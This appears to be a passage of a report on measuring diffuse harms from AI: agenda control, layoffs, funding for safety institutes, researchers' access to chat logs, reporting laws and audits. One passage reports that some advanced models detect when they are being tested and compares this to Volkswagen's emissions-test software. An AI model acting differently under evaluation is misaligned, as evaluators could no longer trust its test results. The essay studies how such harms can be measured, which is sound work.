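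The measure works well when AI systems have votes, but it is much harder to apply when they prepare the choices for human voters, a role Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Suppose an AI system reduces 200 proposals to a shortlist of three, and a committee of five people votes on those. Counting votes would show complete human control. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how officials can keep the right to sign while losing practical control over what they sign, because software has already selected and ranked the material they see. One way to measure this loss of control would be to give the committee a random sample of the rejected proposals and count how often it preferred one of them to those on the shortlist.

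Other existing and proposed measures cover different things. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would combine several indicators of power among the groups that build AI or are affected by it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. Anthropic has measured what it calls disempowerment, but in individual users' chats.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of how much people use AI also fail to distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may have lost control of their product, or they may be building exactly what they want much faster.

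The post suggests testing human overseers by sending them cases they ought to stop. For example, a benefits office could plant 100 wrong decisions among the thousands its staff approve each year. If staff caught 70 before the office adopted AI and 30 afterwards, their approval would have become a weaker check on errors. This test has a defined quantity and a denominator, and it has a baseline if the office also runs it before adopting the software. A reply objects that the test would mostly catch failures that are easy to anticipate. It would miss, for instance, staff who notice a mistake but stay silent because they fear liability.

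### Job losses

Employment statistics do not show which jobs would still exist without AI. In most other respects, job loss is better measured than the other harms. It is plainly an injury, and statisticians have defined employment, surveyed representative samples and published the results for decades.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 American layoffs blamed on AI, against 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. Subtracting one figure from the other would make little sense, because the layoffs have accumulated since May 2023 and many of the people laid off will have found other work. Most of them probably could not have taken a construction job either.

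The count of AI-linked layoffs depends on the reasons employers give. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or avoid mentioning AI because it fears bad publicity. These biases push in opposite directions, so the true number could be higher or lower than the count. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, adds that the bank has not shown how it counts.

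Even taken at face value, the total averages only about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the October 2026 figure was only about 1,200. Yet Sarah Dong, the Goldman strategist behind the analysis, wrote that the effect of AI had become "increasingly visible in recent months". She pointed to weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and to rising unemployment among young technology workers.

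Those observations are compatible with few layoffs, because companies can shrink without dismissing anyone. If a firm has 100 junior staff, 20 of whom leave each year for other jobs, and it stops replacing them, it will have 80 after a year without any layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. In such a market, layoff counts are a poor way to detect falling employment.

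Payroll records can reveal a shortfall in hiring. Faisal cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which put employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI about 19% below its expected level. This is better evidence than employers' explanations because it covers unfilled jobs and does not rely on anyone's stated motive.

But the 19% depends on an estimate of how many young people those occupations would otherwise have employed. If technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, fewer young programmers would have had jobs even without AI. Researchers can test such explanations by comparing young and older workers in the same firms, or firms that adopted AI at different times. If the gap between young and older workers opened in each firm soon after it adopted AI, interest rates would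 be a less likely cause.

### How far the chemical comparison holds

AI models change within months, so by the time a study of a particular model is finished, many people will be using a different one. The Polish colonoscopy data date from 2021–22 but appeared in August 2025, and the Norwegian trial, which began in 2021, appeared in June 2026. By contrast, studies of PFOS done decades apart can measure the same substance, because the molecule doesn't change. According to the forever-chemicals essay, even a small adjustment to an AI model can change how safe it is.

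Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the effects of a type of use instead of a particular model. Taves's method for organic fluorine similarly could detect a class of compounds before anyone had identified them. A yearly test of doctors' unaided skill would remain useful whichever software their hospitals bought. If the results changed, researchers would still have to find out which software was responsible.

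Unlike PFOS in a blood sample, AI models can also adapt to the tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that OpenAI found material from several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, and that some advanced models can detect when they are being tested. It compares the risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran.

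This problem mainly affects tests of models. Measurements of people are harder to distort in this way, because developers do not train a model on payroll records or on the number of adenomas that doctors find without it. But such measurements are also less common. The same article cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release was less developed than testing before release.

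The comparison with chemicals also tends to leave out benefits. AI often helps the same people it may harm, whereas people gain nothing from having PFOS in their blood. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose a clinic's rate is 28.4% before it adopts AI, then 36.5% with AI switched on and 22.4% with it off. The clinic will find adenomas in more patients overall than before if it uses AI in more than 43% of colonoscopies. If AI brings no benefit, as Pedersen and colleagues found for experienced doctors, nothing offsets the loss of unaided skill. An instrument that measured only unaided skill could not distinguish these two situations.

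Unlike limits on a chemical, limits on AI systems that produce text and images also raise questions of free expression, as the forever-chemicals essay acknowledges.

Chat logs are still the main advantage that researchers studying AI harms have over those studying chemicals. McFarland and colleagues had to use petrol sales to estimate childhood lead exposure, but a researcher with complete logs could look up what each person had used. Logs are most useful, though, for harms to people who use AI directly. Someone may never have opened a chatbot and still have a job application ranked low by AI, read AI-written articles or depend on a benefits office that uses AI. Records of those exposures would have to come from employers, publishers or public agencies.

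If people keep them, text archives may preserve evidence of convergence in writing, and hiring records may preserve evidence of discrimination, as teeth and snow preserved evidence of lead. Unaided skill and private belief leave no such record. Unless someone tests how well radiologists read scans without AI in 2026, researchers in 2040 will have no way to measure it.

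## Who pays for measuring AI harms and who holds the data

Governments already fund institutes that could test how well doctors and other workers do their jobs without AI. But the detailed parts of the institutes' published plans mostly concern the danger that an AI model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon.

### Government budgets

None of the published figures in the table separates out money for studying effects on users or society.

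| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year until 2029–30 | Maintaining current operations |
| The same institute's Challenge Fund | £5m in total | Research on security threats |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | £1.6bn over four years | AI research in general |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | At least $55m in fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement science |
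| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | $11m, with $28m requested for fiscal 2027 | Testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying Chinese models, tracking AI progress |
| EU AI Office | €9m tender in 2025 | Systemic risks of general-purpose models |

The figures for the British institute come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which gives only a total for each year. Some of the institute's staff worked on the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, so it does study effects on users, but the totals don't show how much it spends on that research. The department also planned to spend £130 million in 2025–26, about twice the institute's budget, on the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards for physical and chemical measurement.

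The Challenge Fund awards up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If a team had that much to study chatbot users instead, and following one person for a year cost £100, it could follow 2,000 people, half of them in a comparison group. A study that size could detect an average difference of about 0.125 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the estimated effect of leaded petrol on IQ, but it would be too small to count rare injuries.

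UKRI, which distributes most of Britain's public research money, has about £400 million a year for AI. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* illustrates UKRI's AI research with a system that finds faults on railways and a project that helps analyse brain scans. The total does not show how much will go to studying AI's effects on people.

In the United States, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement science in fiscal 2026 and allowed up to $10 million of it to go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11 million and list the work it would do with the $28 million requested for the following year, which does not include studying effects on users. Members of Congress who supported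 this work argued in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that testing AI would help the country keep its lead in the technology.

The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The cut could matter for measuring diffuse harms too, since NIST's reference materials helped different laboratories' PFAS measurements agree more closely, and researchers who test chatbots for psychological harm have few shared standards. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

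The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reports that the office sought outside help with the "systemic risks" of these models. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and to society as a whole, so the office could in principle pay for research on diffuse harms. But it may not have enough people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

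Funders have good reasons to spend money on catastrophic risks. One attack could kill many people at once, and a tester with access to a model can quickly check whether it gives dangerous instructions. Researchers have to follow people for months or years to measure emotional dependence, so a funder that prefers quick results will keep choosing tests of models over studies of people, even if the slow harm turns out to be larger.

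### Companies and foundations

There appears to be no public total for what AI companies spend studying their products' effects on people. One of the few available figures is small. In late 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. Internal studies, such as Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations, also require staff time and computing power, but the companies do not usually publish what these cost.

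Foundations have promised more money. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Several suspected diffuse harms fall within those subjects. But the pledge covers many kinds of grant, and the total does not separate measurement from advocacy or building new tools.

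Sameer Pujari, who leads the World Health Organization's work on AI, said the spread of AI "has far outstripped investment in understanding its impact on mental health". SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) quotes him in an account of several groups that reached similar conclusions that year. The missing totals make his claim hard to check, but the available figures are consistent with it.

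### What outsiders can get

AI companies hold the conversation logs that researchers need, so more money alone would not give researchers access to them. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, thinks AI companies' staff are almost certainly tracking signs of harm. It complains that the companies don't publish their data or detailed methods, so nobody else can repeat the work or compare companies. This is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which explained its method in *Who's in Charge?*, but outsiders still cannot apply it to the same conversations.

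Researchers have therefore looked for conversations elsewhere. To build WildChat, one of the best-known public collections, they offered people free use of ChatGPT through a separate website in return for permission to publish the chats. The original version has about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People who know that strangers may read their chats will probably reveal less, and those who found the website may have been more interested in technology than most. Because the users are anonymous, researchers cannot contact them a year later to ask how they are. Researchers could also learn little about the chatbots people use now from even a perfect sample of 2024 chats.

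Researchers can also send test messages to a model through its programming interface, or API, which lets other software use the model directly. They can collect as many replies as they can afford, but these may differ from what ordinary users see. The Center for Humane Technology points out that on chatgpt.com and claude.ai, the companies add their own instructions, design the page and control which model replies. A test through the API could miss a problem that those instructions cause, or find one that they prevent. Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, does not offer researchers an API, although its users may be among those most at risk.

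Users can also donate their chats. ChatGPT lets people download their history, and European data-protection law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. Researchers can then ask donors about their health and follow them over time, which public collections do not allow. But people choose whether to donate, and this can skew the sample. Suppose 2% of users are dependent on a chatbot. They would make up 5.8% of donors if they were three times as likely as others to donate, but only 0.7% if shame made them a third as likely. Researchers could not tell from the donated chats alone which had happened.

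Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must use the data to study systemic risks, which include harm to people's mental well-being. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But EU lawmakers wrote the act with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. Even if it covers ChatGPT's search results, a researcher might not be able to get data on a private conversation about loneliness.

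The EU AI Office has stronger powers than researchers do. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that on 29 August the office sent requests to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about safety, security, copyright and transparency.

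Access to a model would let the office see how it replies, but not what happened to the people who used it. To learn about users, the office would have to ask companies for their counts of troubling conversations and their classifiers' error rates. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a panel of 60 independent experts who advise the office and national regulators, and who could help interpret these figures. But companies can expect the office to protect their trade secrets, so a regulator might learn of a problem that other scientists can't study.

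### New independent projects

The Center for Humane Technology has started a programme called Humane Evals to measure what AI does to people. In the organisation's August 2026 podcast *We Measure What AI Can Do*, co-founder Aza Raskin discussed the programme with Imran Khan, who leads it, and Jared Moore, a computer scientist who studies chatbots' psychological effects. The organisation is building a prototype test and assembling a small steering group, which may begin by trying to improve researchers' access to data.

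The programme's premise is that companies compete to improve any score customers can see. If a public table ranked chatbots by how well they handled a crisis or encouraged users to think for themselves, companies might compete on that too. But they might also train their models to pass the test without treating real users any better. The organisation recognises this risk and acknowledges that traits such as sycophancy are proxies for harm. Researchers may be measuring these traits mainly because they are easy to see in a transcript.

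Its list of technical problems is a useful guide to what researchers would have to fix with new money. A realistic test needs a long conversation. If testers script the user's messages, those messages cannot react to the chatbot's replies. A second AI model playing the user can react, but perhaps not as a person would. AI judges tend to favour models from their own family. Research groups also keep inventing their own definitions and scoring rules, which makes their results hard to combine.

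The AI Psychological Research Coalition works more directly with psychologists. The psychologist Zak Stein founded it with support from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Fairplay (2026) announced its launch in February, when it was called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition.

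The coalition invites adults whose mood, behaviour or relationships changed after long use of AI to submit their stories anonymously for research. These reports could suggest which harms to look for but, like incident databases, cannot show how common those harms are. Children cannot take part, although they are one of the coalition's main concerns.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference in Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (NPR, 2026). The coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a common programme for research and policy. According to SmarterArticles, the participants agreed on seven subjects: mental illness, thinking and learning, relationships, emotions and identity,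 dependence, knowledge and information, and child development. They also planned to share research infrastructure and keep a literature review up to date, and promised to coordinate funding opportunities.

Those subjects cover most of the suspected harms to chatbot users, but they leave out people affected by AI they don't use themselves, such as job applicants whom software ranks a little lower. Several of the coalition's backers campaign for restrictions on technology companies, and its literature review describes the project as an effort to "bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners, like companies, can choose questions that suit them. The coalition could reduce that risk by publishing its methods before collecting data and by measuring benefits as well as harms.

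Some of the most useful independent work needs no help from AI companies. Mitch Prinstein, the North Carolina psychologist who helped found the coalition, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state. SmarterArticles reports that more than half already used chatbots, and that roughly two to four in every classroom (8% to 16% of a class of 25) would rather interact with an AI than with another child. If Prinstein repeated the survey every year with 2,000 randomly chosen pupils, the smallest rise he could reliably detect would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat larger if pupils at the same school tend to give similar answers.

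A wider survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, found that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, and nearly three quarters had done so by age 13. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that how children used chatbots was related to their mental health. A single survey cannot show which came first. But surveys also count children who do not use chatbots, whom no company's logs can cover.

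### Reporting duties and audits

The American Psychological Association (2025) warned in November that general-purpose chatbots had "little to no" monitoring after release. Since then, several new rules and proposals have included reporting requirements for companies, but they would produce very different kinds of data.

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, comes closest to measuring a diffuse harm. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and they must measure those thoughts with evidence-based methods. The office must publish the data.

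The referral count will be hard to interpret without the number of users and the error rates. Suppose one company makes 10,000 referrals a year and another makes 2,000. The first may have five times as many users, or more users in distress, or software that refers people at the first mention of sadness. A company could halve its count by making its software less sensitive, which would make its product look safer while leaving more people without help. California could avoid much of this confusion by requiring companies to report how many people used the chatbot and how often the software missed a person in danger.

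Reports of AI layoffs would have a different weakness, because they would rely on the employer's own explanation, as Goldman's layoff count does. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. They would also report jobs left unfilled because of AI, which layoff counts miss. New York already asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if automation contributed, which has the same weakness. Combined with payroll records, though, these reports could help economists work out which firms adopted AI and when.

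Laws on the most advanced AI models require developers to report serious incidents promptly. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives them 72 hours. These laws mainly concern events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI system that caused one extra death in each of 1,000 towns would kill far more than 50 people, but there would be no single incident to report.

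Audits could add information about how users are doing if auditors are assigned to examine it. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own safety procedures will not learn this.

An auditor could instead check the companies' counts of users in distress. Reading a random sample of flagged conversations would reveal false alarms fairly easily, but missed cases are much harder to find. If the software misses 2 people in every 10,000 it does not flag, an auditor who reads the chats of 1,000 unflagged users will probably find none. A more efficient method would be to read mostly the chats of users the software nearly flagged, plus a smaller random sample of the rest, and weight the results to represent all users.

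### The case for and against company studies

Only the AI companies can currently study millions of private conversations as they happen. They can compare users before and after a change to the model and fix a problem without waiting for a journal to publish it. Some have voluntarily released unflattering results. Anthropic published evidence that users often give high ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, and OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning. Outsiders would know much less without these results.

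Privacy is also a good reason not to hand over the logs. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they typed into a search box, and removing names from a long conversation about someone's marriage or illness may not hide who wrote it.

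Critics reply that a company with exclusive access decides which questions to ask and which answers to release. Its published results can all be accurate and still mislead. If a company runs ten studies and publishes the four least damaging, readers cannot correct for the other six because they don't know about them. The records of Kehoe's laboratory and 3M show that this concern is reasonable, but they are not evidence that AI companies are hiding comparable findings, and publishing one unflattering paper is not evidence that a company has disclosed everything.

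A compromise would be to let outsiders choose the questions while the conversations stay on the company's computers:

1. Independent researchers define the harm and publish their method before they see any results.
2. Each company runs the same classifier on a random sample of its conversations.
3. An auditor checks samples of flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate the error rates.
4. The auditor publishes the totals for each company, whatever they show.

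CFC makers accepted part of this arrangement when they gave their production figures to an accounting firm that published only the total. For chatbots, separate figures for each company would be more useful, because users and regulators need to know which products are safer. Companies may resist being compared in this way, so a regulator would probably have to require it. Researchers would also need some users' consent to contact them later, because even complete logs don't record what happened to people after they stopped using the chatbot.
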